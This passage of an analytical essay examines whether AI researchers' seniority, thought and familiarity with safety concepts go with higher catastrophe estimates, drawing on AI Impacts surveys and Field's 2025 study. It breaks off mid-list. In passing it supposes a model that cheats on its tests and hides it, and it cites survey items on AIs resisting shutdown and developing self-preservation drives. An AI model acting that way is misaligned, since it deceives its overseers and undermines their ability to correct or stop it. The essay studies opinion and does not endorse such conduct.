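# Does deeper technical engagement with AI go with higher estimates of AI catastrophe?

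## What is being compared, and how could engagement and risk estimates be linked?

Since 2016, survey teams have repeatedly asked people who work on artificial intelligence how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a disaster of similar size. Other teams have asked safety specialists, skilled forecasters and the public much the same question. The answers differ a great deal. If the people who know AI best are also the most worried, that gives everyone else a reason to worry only if their knowledge caused the worry.

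In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger does alignment research at Anthropic, meaning work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. He publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Such people may have seen things outsiders haven't. But people who already expected AI to be dangerous may also be the ones who apply for alignment jobs, in which case the alarm among alignment researchers would mostly reflect who applied.

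The same caution applies when researchers are not worried. In its *FAQ* on how it polls AI researchers, AI Impacts recalls a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and grants that this would be strong grounds for reassurance if true. Even then, the strength of that reassurance would depend largely on whether the researchers were calm because of what they knew or because they had never looked into the matter.

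### What a catastrophe estimate is

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The wording for these outcomes comes from the AI Impacts survey, which went to authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to steer what happens to them. For example, AI systems might make every important decision, and nobody could switch them off. AI Impacts chose the broader wording to include outcomes that effectively end humanity even if some humans survive. The group acknowledges that, as a result, nobody can tell how much of a person's estimate refers to literal extinction.

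An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is a judgement, because there are no past cases to count. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that experts have no track record at predicting AI of general human ability, however well they know current systems. So nobody can check whether the things they call 10% likely happen about a tenth of the time.

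Questions that sound alike can also pick out different events. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys and compare them with other polls. The questions they describe include these:

- In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, where forecasters and experts estimated extinction risks and tried to persuade one another, Karger and colleagues asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Disempowerment does not count, and there is a deadline.
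- AI Impacts wrote three versions of its extinction-or-disempowerment question for 2023 and gave each respondent one at random. One has no deadline. Another counts only catastrophes that come from human inability to control advanced AI, which seems to leave out a dictator who kills with an obedient system. The remaining version covers the next 100 years.
- All respondents to the AI Impacts survey also said how good or bad they expected the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence to be, by splitting 100% among five outcomes. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
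- Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers in 2022 whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Respondents could only agree or disagree. Someone who puts the chance at 2% might well agree, and a nuclear war could leave billions of people alive.

AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

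Some of these differences have a fixed direction. A consistent person gives extinction alone no more than extinction or disempowerment together, and gives the next 100 years no more than all of time. The HLMI question is harder to compare because respondents must assume that HLMI arrives. To turn such an answer into an overall estimate one needs

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI) × P(catastrophe if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(catastrophe if no HLMI).

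A researcher who thinks HLMI is 80% likely, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% with HLMI and 1% without it, has an overall estimate of 8.2%. Even this calculation assumes that "extremely bad" means catastrophe, which it may not. A respondent could count a permanent world dictatorship as "extremely bad", and AI Impacts found that some respondents named risks other than extinction in their written comments.

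Other surveys define "catastrophe" more broadly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts, skilled forecasters and the public about AI, has asked about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a three-round survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. A single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage, so high estimates on that question are very little evidence about extinction.

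### Median, mean and threshold share

Suppose five researchers give catastrophe estimates of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 12%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total divided by five, which is 6%. If the most worried researcher answers 90% instead of 12%, the median is still 5%, but the mean rises to 21.6%.

A group's mean risk estimate can be much higher than its median. When asked about the risk without a deadline, AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with estimates from an audience at Harvard. When one group has a higher mean than another but the same median, the difference often comes from a minority with very high estimates, and it would be wrong to say that the group's typical member is more worried.

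Survey reports also give threshold shares, such as the proportion who "gave at least 10%". In the example, that share is two in five both before and after the change. A threshold share doesn't reflect how far above the threshold anyone is, but it is sensitive to whether answers exactly at the threshold count. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 10%, and using "more than 10%" would cut the share in the example to one in five. Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same set of results, though their chart shows that they mean 10% or higher.

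### Five kinds of engagement

"Technical engagement" covers five separate things: seniority, research specialty, time spent thinking about the risks, familiarity with safety concepts, and work on alignment. Five hypothetical examples of researchers show how loosely these are related.

- Ruth has worked on computer vision for 25 years, and other researchers have cited her papers 40,000 times. She has never considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe. On seniority, which surveys gauge by citations, by the year someone started a PhD or by years in the field, she is near the top.
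- Tomasz, four years out of his doctorate, trains large language models to write better code. His specialty keeps him close to the newest systems. It is capabilities research, work aimed mainly at making AI systems more able, and he follows the safety debate about as closely as he follows cricket.
- Ingrid proves theorems about learning algorithms. She has turned the question of catastrophe over in her mind for ten years, mostly alone, and has read almost none of the safety literature. Her distinction is time spent thinking.
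- Dev, a robotics student, spent one term in a reading group and can explain the standard safety concepts. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. He is familiar with the arguments and thinks they are wrong.
- Wanjiru finished her master's degree last year and works on alignment. She has hardly any citations and thinks of little else.

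Ruth is decades more senior than Wanjiru but trails her on every measure related to the risks. Which of them is "more engaged" depends on the measure chosen, and a survey could find that risk estimates rise with one measure and fall with another.

The measures are also less precise than their names imply. For time spent thinking, AI Impacts uses a five-step scale that runs from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal", for people who call the topic a particular interest. But the topic is the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so a researcher who has worried for years about mass unemployment could choose the top answer without having thought about extinction. Similarly, Grace and colleagues define AI safety research broadly, as work aimed primarily at minimizing the potential risks of AI systems. Their examples include policy research and, for half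 the 2023 respondents, work on bias in AI models, so many people who do safety research in this sense do no alignment research.

### Four possible links

If people who score high on one of these measures give higher catastrophe estimates, four broad explanations are possible, and several can be true at once.

People with deeper technical engagement may have learned from evidence. Suppose Tomasz watches a model cheat on its tests and conceal it, and he raises his estimate of catastrophe from 2% to 8%. Anyone else who saw this would have some reason to raise their estimate too, so his higher number is informative to people who didn't see it. Evidence can also lower estimates. Tomasz might be reassured if the behavior took only an afternoon to fix.

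Selection occurs when people join a group, stay in it or answer surveys as members of it because of what they already believe. Wanjiru may have gone into alignment because the idea of catastrophe frightened her at nineteen. Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that those of their respondents who think a lot about the effects of advanced AI do so because they are concerned. Departures also change who is left to survey. For example, Coxon's resignation removed one alarmed person from any later poll of Anthropic's staff.

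Selection into answering is the easiest kind of selection to quantify. In January 2024, in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked through a hypothetical case in which worried researchers are three times as likely to reply as the rest. If 200 of 1,000 researchers give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, and 30% of them reply compared with 10% of the other 800, the survey collects 60 worried answers and 80 others. The worried share of answers is then 43%, about double the true 20%. Christiano was asking how large the bias might be and had no evidence that it was this large. AI Impacts tries to limit this bias by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress".

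Selection does not always push estimates up. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This is plausible, since people seldom spend a career on something they expect to fail. But someone who is optimistic about what AI will be able to do can still expect disaster.

Shared exposure means that members of a group agree because they met the same arguments. If forty alignment researchers all read the same few essays as students, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among forty people who formed their views independently. When the errors of n people have an average correlation of r, their average estimate is about as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. For forty people and a correlation of 0.5, that is just under two. Shared exposure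 differs from selection because the readers could all have started out neutral. The essays may still be right, but the number of readers they convinced adds little evidence beyond the merits of their arguments.

The remaining explanation is a third factor that affects both engagement and estimates. Age could be one, if younger researchers are more likely to work on alignment and also, perhaps for unrelated reasons, more likely to give high probabilities for any dramatic event. Alignment researchers would then seem more worried than their colleagues overall, but not more worried than colleagues of the same age. The effect of employer is harder to predict. People at a leading AI company see unreleased models, have colleagues with strong opinions and often hold a financial stake in the firm, and these may push their estimates in different directions.

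All of these links can operate in one person. Suppose Wanjiru reads an essay about AI risk at nineteen, chooses her career because of it, joins a company where everyone has read the same essay, and then learns from the experiments she runs. One survey answer from her at twenty-five cannot show how much each step contributed to her estimate of the risk. Separating their effects requires other data, such as estimates from the same people before and after they engage.

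### Who gets asked

Most of the large surveys go to conference authors. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, explained why in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, saying, "People are interested in what AI researchers think about these things". For the 2023 survey, her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six leading venues, and 15% of those they reached took part. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the December 2024 survey went to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in that sample, because their employers publish less and less at those venues.

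Safety staff are a much smaller population. Polls of them tend to recruit through particular organisations, mailing lists or meetings, so the results depend heavily on whom the organiser can reach. This sampling problem is worse for audiences at public events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection among the likely reasons its Harvard audience answered so differently from AI researchers.

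Superforecasters are people who have proved accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, whatever their profession. The XPT figures that Grace and colleagues cite cover 88 of them, alongside 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk and 15 experts on existential risk in general. A superforecaster may know little about neural networks, and earned the title on questions that resolved soon enough to score, unlike questions about extinction by 2100.

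Polls of the public provide a baseline, since most respondents score low on all five measures of engagement. Some groups overlap, so an alignment researcher who publishes at one of the six venues also counts as a conference author. AI Impacts thinks such researchers are probably more likely than their colleagues to answer its survey, but that there are too few of them to change the overall median much.

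## Do senior and highly cited AI researchers give higher estimates?

Senior AI researchers seem to give much the same answers as their colleagues, and those who have spent longest in their field may be slightly less worried. The main evidence is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, for which Grace and colleagues published results by citations, PhD start year and years in the current field. These results cover only the "extremely bad" outcome in the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so they are close to catastrophe estimates but not identical to them.

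### How AI Impacts recruited its 2023 sample

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. That rate is not unusually low for such a long mailing list. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, and based on that analysis they expected about 10% for a list as long as theirs.

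Before the main mailing, the team offered 5% of the addresses $50 to complete a survey that took about 16 minutes, and offered another 5% nothing. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered it to everyone. The payment is probably a stronger incentive for doctoral students than for full professors.

The vaguely worded invitation included links to earlier surveys and some of the team's names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could have guessed that risk would come up. According to AI Impacts, people who opened the survey could view three pages before answering anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 left without answering a question, and 95% of the rest finished. Few people can therefore have quit because of the extinction questions, but these figures don't cover people who ignored the email.

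### The seniority figures

Grace and colleagues report the share of each group that gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance:

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 100+ citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000+ citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000+ citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5+ years in current field | 54.4% |
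| 10+ years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20+ years in current field | 48.0% |

The paper concludes that seniority had little effect. The group that differed most from the overall figure was people with at least 20 years in their field. Their figure was ten points lower, which goes against the idea that experience makes people more alarmed.

For moderately senior researchers, the result depends on how seniority is measured. The figure for those with at least 100 citations is above the overall figure, while the figure for those with at least five years in their field is below it. The two measures can give different results because citations depend on subfield as well as seniority. Someone who has worked on large language models for three years can easily have 100 citations, while someone who has spent fifteen years in a less active branch of logic may not.

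A 5% threshold also makes small differences of opinion look larger. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%, so about a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, probably exactly 5% in most cases. If half of that fifth had answered 4% instead, the overall share giving at least 5% would have been about 48%, the same as for the 20-year veterans. Fewer than half of the veterans gave at least 5%, so their median is below 5%, but it could be only just below.

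### Overlapping groups of unknown size

The table counts everyone with at least 10,000 citations in the 1,000+ and 100+ groups too, and it doesn't give the size of any group, so it can't be used to work out what people in the separate bands think. Suppose 300 respondents have at least 100 citations. If 120 of them have at least 1,000, the published figures imply that 64.5% of the other 180 gave at least 5%. If 240 have at least 1,000, the figures imply that 75.5% of the other 60 did.

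Because the groups overlap, the steady decline with years in the field is also weaker evidence than it looks. The 5-year and 10-year groups include the people with 20 years' experience, so a low result among those people lowers all three figures, and the three rows are not independent findings.

The citation groups may also be small. Grace and colleagues looked up citation counts for a random sample of 369 respondents, so the citation rows in the table probably cover at most 369 people. The same appendix charts forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, split by citation count, and those charts appear to use the same sample. They cover 229 people, which is 62% of 369, and about 62% of all respondents (1,714 people) gave usable forecasts. If 30 of the 369 had 10,000 citations, the 56.3% figure would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, far larger than any difference between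 the citation groups.

The drop among 20-year veterans would be distinguishable from chance only if there were roughly 100 of them. The table may well include fewer, since the chart of HLMI forecasts by time in field splits 208 people into quarters of 36 to 65.

### What else changes with experience

Even a large and precise difference would be hard to interpret, because researchers with more experience are also older and entered the field in a different period. A single survey can't separate the effect of 20 years' experience from the effect of having started in 2003. Researchers who started in 2003 learned AI before deep learning took over and have watched many confident forecasts fail, while those who started in 2020 arrived to find language models and a public argument about extinction. If the first group is less worried, that may reflect good judgement, an outdated picture of the technology,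 or age.

Differences in subfield could also explain a gap between age groups, since older researchers may be more common in areas such as planning and logic, and younger ones in deep learning. "Years in current field" is a poor measure of overall seniority too. If Ruth, the computer vision researcher with 25 years' experience, switched to language models, she would drop from the top of this measure to the bottom.

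Earlier surveys offer weak evidence that newcomers are not much more worried than the researchers before them. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for five years, so about half had started there after the 2016 AI Impacts survey. If they were much more worried than their predecessors, the median should have risen. But the median can stay the same even when many answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, it did not move, while the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

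Two other early surveys are harder to compare. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to NeurIPS and ICML authors, whose median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which respondents gave about a one in three chance that HLMI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad". That figure includes outcomes far milder than catastrophe, so it does not show that researchers were more worried then.

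### Senior researchers who did not reply

The team behind the 2023 survey compared public records for a sample of 369 respondents and 589 people who had not replied to find out whom the survey had missed. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as invitees overall. The overall response rate was 15%, so about 10% of these highly cited researchers replied.

Their underrepresentation in the sample has little effect on the overall result by itself, because those who replied answered much like everyone else. If they made up a fifth of respondents, correcting their share would change the overall 57.8% by about 0.1 percentage points.

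A difference in views between those who replied and the nine-tenths who didn't would matter much more. If highly cited researchers who give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome were twice as likely to reply as those who don't, the 59% in the table would imply a true figure of about 42% among all highly cited researchers. If the less worried ones were twice as likely to reply, the true figure would be about 74%. Either bias would be larger than any difference between groups in the table.

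Some evidence suggests that the real bias is smaller. Grace and colleagues suggest that senior researchers may just be busier, and being busy is little indication of someone's view of extinction. AI Impacts knows of a few people who avoided the survey because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might be 10% of non-respondents, but the group doubts that the share is so high. Alignment researchers are probably keener than average to reply, but only 10.3% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, which roughly limits how many alignment researchers the sample could include. However, these checks apply to the sample as a whole, and the effect of opinions on who replies could be different among senior researchers.

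### The fourth survey

AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site Smartmania, reports that across 1,489 answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%. About a tenth of the people contacted replied, a lower rate than in 2023, which increases the risk of nonresponse bias.

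The new median of 10% is twice the 2023 figure, but opinion may have changed only a little. Nearly all respondents answered, so the new figures seem to combine the different wordings of the question. Combining the three 2023 wordings in the same way gives a median of 5%, but roughly 47% of respondents had already answered 10% or more. If another three or four in every hundred had done so, the 2023 median would have been 10%.

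These results combine all respondents, so they cannot show whether senior researchers had become more worried than junior ones. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey that appears to be this one. About half of the researchers therefore answered between 1% and 25%, with about a quarter below that range and a quarter above it. A gap of a few percentage points between senior and junior researchers would explain little of this disagreement, most of which would be within each group.

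### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Public debate about seniority and risk often focuses on a few famous researchers, who disagree with each other. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are among the most cited people in computer science, and they shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has dismissed the idea.

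Their views cannot show a correlation between seniority and concern, though, because all three are at the same level of seniority. Three people are also too few to support much of a conclusion about eminent researchers in general. Even in a random sample, two out of three being worried would be compatible with anything from 9% to 99% of their peers being worried.

Researchers quoted in the press are not a random sample, because people choose whether to speak publicly and journalists choose whom to quote. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. A researcher whose estimate is still 2% would be unlikely to make headlines.

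Public statements also tend not to give probabilities that can be compared. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

Many of the disagreements are about particular mechanisms, and general standing in AI is of limited help in judging those. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls human extinction the most likely outcome and suggests that an AI might make new organisms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, replies that such work fails if a single ingredient, temperature or step is wrong. Xing's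 training in microbiology is more relevant to this point than his citation count.

Interviews can reach less famous people, but they have the same sampling problem. Smartmania describes a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade had filmed 22 interviews and released 12. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

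## Do researchers who have thought more about the risks give higher estimates?

Researchers who have thought more about the risks do give higher estimates, but probably only slightly higher. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median catastrophe estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought only a little or very little. In their paper on the survey, Grace and colleagues also report a much larger gap on a related question, but that result conflicts with other figures in the paper and is probably a mistake.

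### The gap on the extinction questions

AI Impacts assigned the three wordings of its extinction question at random, so both groups should have answered roughly the same mix of wordings. Wording is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the groups.

A gap of four percentage points between medians can come from a fairly modest difference in opinion. Few people answer 6%, 7% or 8%, so a group's median tends to jump from 5% to 10% when about half its members give 10% or more. The high-thought group's median of 9% suggests that it was very close to that point. Across the whole sample, about 47% gave at least 10%. If half of the high-thought group did, and people in the middle of the scale matched the overall figure, then about 40% of the low-thought group did. That would be a real difference, but most of the disagreement would still be within each group.

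The high-thought group is also much broader than a set of specialists. It has 1,113 members, about two in five respondents, and at most about a quarter of them chose the top answer, "a great deal". Ingrid, the theorist who has thought about the question for ten years, would be in the same group as someone who became interested when ChatGPT came out. If only long reflection changes people's minds, combining the two answers would hide much of the effect.

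### Two tables that cannot both be right

The larger gap concerns the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues split the answers by amount of thought in two separate tables, combined here:

| | Thought "very little" or "a little" (621 people) | Thought "a lot" or "a great deal" (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving over 10% to an extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
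| Share giving over 10% to an extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |
| Median for an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Median for an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group give more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, so it can't be 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict too. If only 41% of the high-thought group give more than 10%, that group's median can't be 15%, and if 68% of the low-thought group give more than 10%, its median can't be 10%.

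The overall results suggest that the shares in the table are wrong and the medians are right. Of the 2,704 people who answered, 38%, or about 1,020, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The shares imply that about 1,000 of them were in the high-thought and low-thought groups (790 and 211). That would leave about 20 of the roughly 970 people in the middle of the scale, or 2%, which is hard to believe when the shares are 71% for the high-thought group and 34% for the low-thought group.

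An accidental swap of the high-thought group's two shares would explain all of this. The correct shares would then be 71% for extremely good outcomes and 41% for extremely bad ones, and the middle group's share for extremely bad outcomes would be about 37%, between 34% and 41%. All four medians would also fit if the shares count people who gave "at least" 10% instead of "more than" 10%, two phrases that the paper mixes up elsewhere. This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic, but anyone can check it against the anonymized responses that AI Impacts has published.

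Grace and colleagues gave the same figures in their January 2024 preprint and the October 2025 journal version, so the conflict is in both. AI Impacts' own results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), gives medians and means for all respondents together. It does not break them down by how much respondents had thought about the risks, and it does not note a correction.

We should therefore set aside the claim that people who had thought more were twice as likely to put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. If the reconstruction is right, the gap shrinks from 37 percentage points to 7, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The high-thought group would also be slightly more likely to expect an extremely good outcome, whereas the published table shows them as much less likely to. More thought would then go with slightly more weight on both extremes,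 rather than with pessimism.

The 9% and 5% medians still hold, because they come from different questions and nothing else in the paper contradicts them. A 7-point gap in the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance is also close to the gap of roughly 10 points calculated above for the extinction questions.

This weakens one of the paper's other arguments. Members of the public give much lower estimates of AI risk after seeing the odds of other rare events, so AI researchers' answers may also be inflated by inexperience with small probabilities. Grace and colleagues reply that respondents who had thought more about AI risk, and so had more practice with such probabilities, gave higher answers. In the preprint, they cited the doubtful table as evidence. The extinction medians still support their reply, but the gap between those medians is small, which is much less reassuring than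 a huge gap would be.

### Why people think about it in the first place

Grace and colleagues presume that thinking about a topic improves predictions about it, but they say the link between thought and risk estimates is hard to interpret because of possible selection effects.

A small amount of this selection would be enough to produce the gap. In the example where half of the high-thought group and 40% of the low-thought group give at least 10%, about 44% of the researchers who give at least 10% have thought a lot about the subject, compared with 38% of the rest. Worried researchers would need to be only about 15% more likely than their colleagues to think a lot about the risks.

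Selection can also happen because people who decide the risks are small stop thinking about them. Suppose a researcher spends a month on the arguments, concludes that the danger is negligible and goes back to work. If a survey asks her five years later how much she has thought about the risks, she might well answer "a little". A colleague who reached the opposite conclusion would have kept reading and would probably answer "a lot". Their answers would suggest that thinking about the risks leads to worry, although both did the same amount of thinking before they made up their minds.

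Region could also contribute. On the extinction questions, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. That gap is as large as the one between respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines and those who had thought less. If researchers educated in Asia are also more likely to say they have thought a lot about the subject, some of the apparent effect of thinking is a difference between regions. AI Impacts has the data to check this by splitting the results by both region and thought.

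### Field's survey of familiarity with safety concepts

Someone can think about AI risk for years without reading safety research, so familiarity with safety concepts has to be measured separately. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Despite the paper's title, the results are levels of agreement, not estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

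Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10% replied. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, but he also wrote to about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge, which funded the study and where Field was himself a fellow. They are therefore not representative of safety researchers in general, and many of them had probably read the same things and discussed them with each other.

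There were also very few of them. Field gives their share as 9.3%, which would be about ten people out of 111. But his percentages for the different occupations match 86 answers exactly: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. The safety researchers' average scores are possible only if seven of them answered. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the averages were:

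| Statement | All | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.98 | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, with welfare that matters | 3.34 | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 2.54 | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
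| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

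AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Academics and people in industry gave similar answers to most of the statements. Safety researchers differed most on whether people overstate catastrophic risks and whether it will always be possible to turn AI off. There were seven safety researchers, so one of them changing an answer from 1 to 5 would move the group's average by almost 0.6, but these two gaps are about three times that size.

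Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is that certain beliefs go together. For example, people who expect AI to remain a tool also tend to think they could switch it off. But these beliefs would also go together if opinions were spread evenly from one view to the other, with most people somewhere in between.

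### A weak correlation

The main result is that people who said they knew the term "instrumental convergence" better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". The term refers to the claim that AI systems would seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. The correlation between familiarity and agreement was −0.23, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none.

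Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, based on the square of the correlation. For 111 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly −0.40 to −0.05, which ranges from a moderate relationship to almost none. If only 86 people answered both questions, the interval is −0.42 to −0.02. Field writes in his conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, which overstates this result.

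Field also had twenty correlations to choose from, one for each pairing of four safety terms with five key beliefs. About one in twenty unrelated pairs will look statistically significant by chance. He reports that some of the pairs were significant, so chance probably doesn't explain all of them, but the correlations he highlights may well overstate the typical relationship.

The few safety researchers in the sample could account for nearly all of the −0.23 correlation. They know the term, and they strongly reject the idea that people overstate the risks. If eight of them averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale of 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged 1.1, the correlation across the whole sample would be about −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. The result may therefore reflect little more than safety researchers' concern about the risks. The correlation among academics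 alone would be much better evidence of whether learning the concepts changes ordinary researchers' minds.

Field also compares people who knew a term fairly well or well with the rest. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off the AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Only about 26 people knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people, and safety researchers presumably make up a good part of the group. Of those who knew "instrumental convergence", 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest, but in a sample this small the gap could easily be due to chance.

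Responses to the statement about risks being "overstated" are also hard to interpret, because they depend on what people have heard. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may agree with the statement after reading an essay that puts it at 90%. Another researcher with the same estimate may disagree if her colleagues treat the subject as a joke.

### How many experts had heard of the term

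According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results Field gives 21% as the share who knew it "well" or "fairly well". He also reports that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so the share who had heard of it must be at least that high, and is probably a good deal higher because the 63% includes those who had only heard of it.

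The experts knew some safety terms much better than others. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. That share was 58% for scalable oversight and 77% for "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

Field found that the most concerned participants were a little less familiar with the machine learning terms, and that safety researchers knew less than others about difficult ones such as Markov random fields. These are a family of probability models that was popular before deep learning, so someone who trained recently might never have needed them. Almost everyone knew the two easier terms, "machine learning algorithms" and "logistic regression", so only two terms could distinguish people with deep knowledge from the rest. This is weak evidence that more worried people know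 less about machine learning, and no evidence that they know more.

### The reading experiment

A survey at one point in time can't show whether people become worried by learning about the risks, so Field also ran a small experiment. Participants rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. The passages were:

- An excerpt from *Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and textbook author, about AI that pursues the wrong objective.
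- An excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies.
- Part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario set in the near future.
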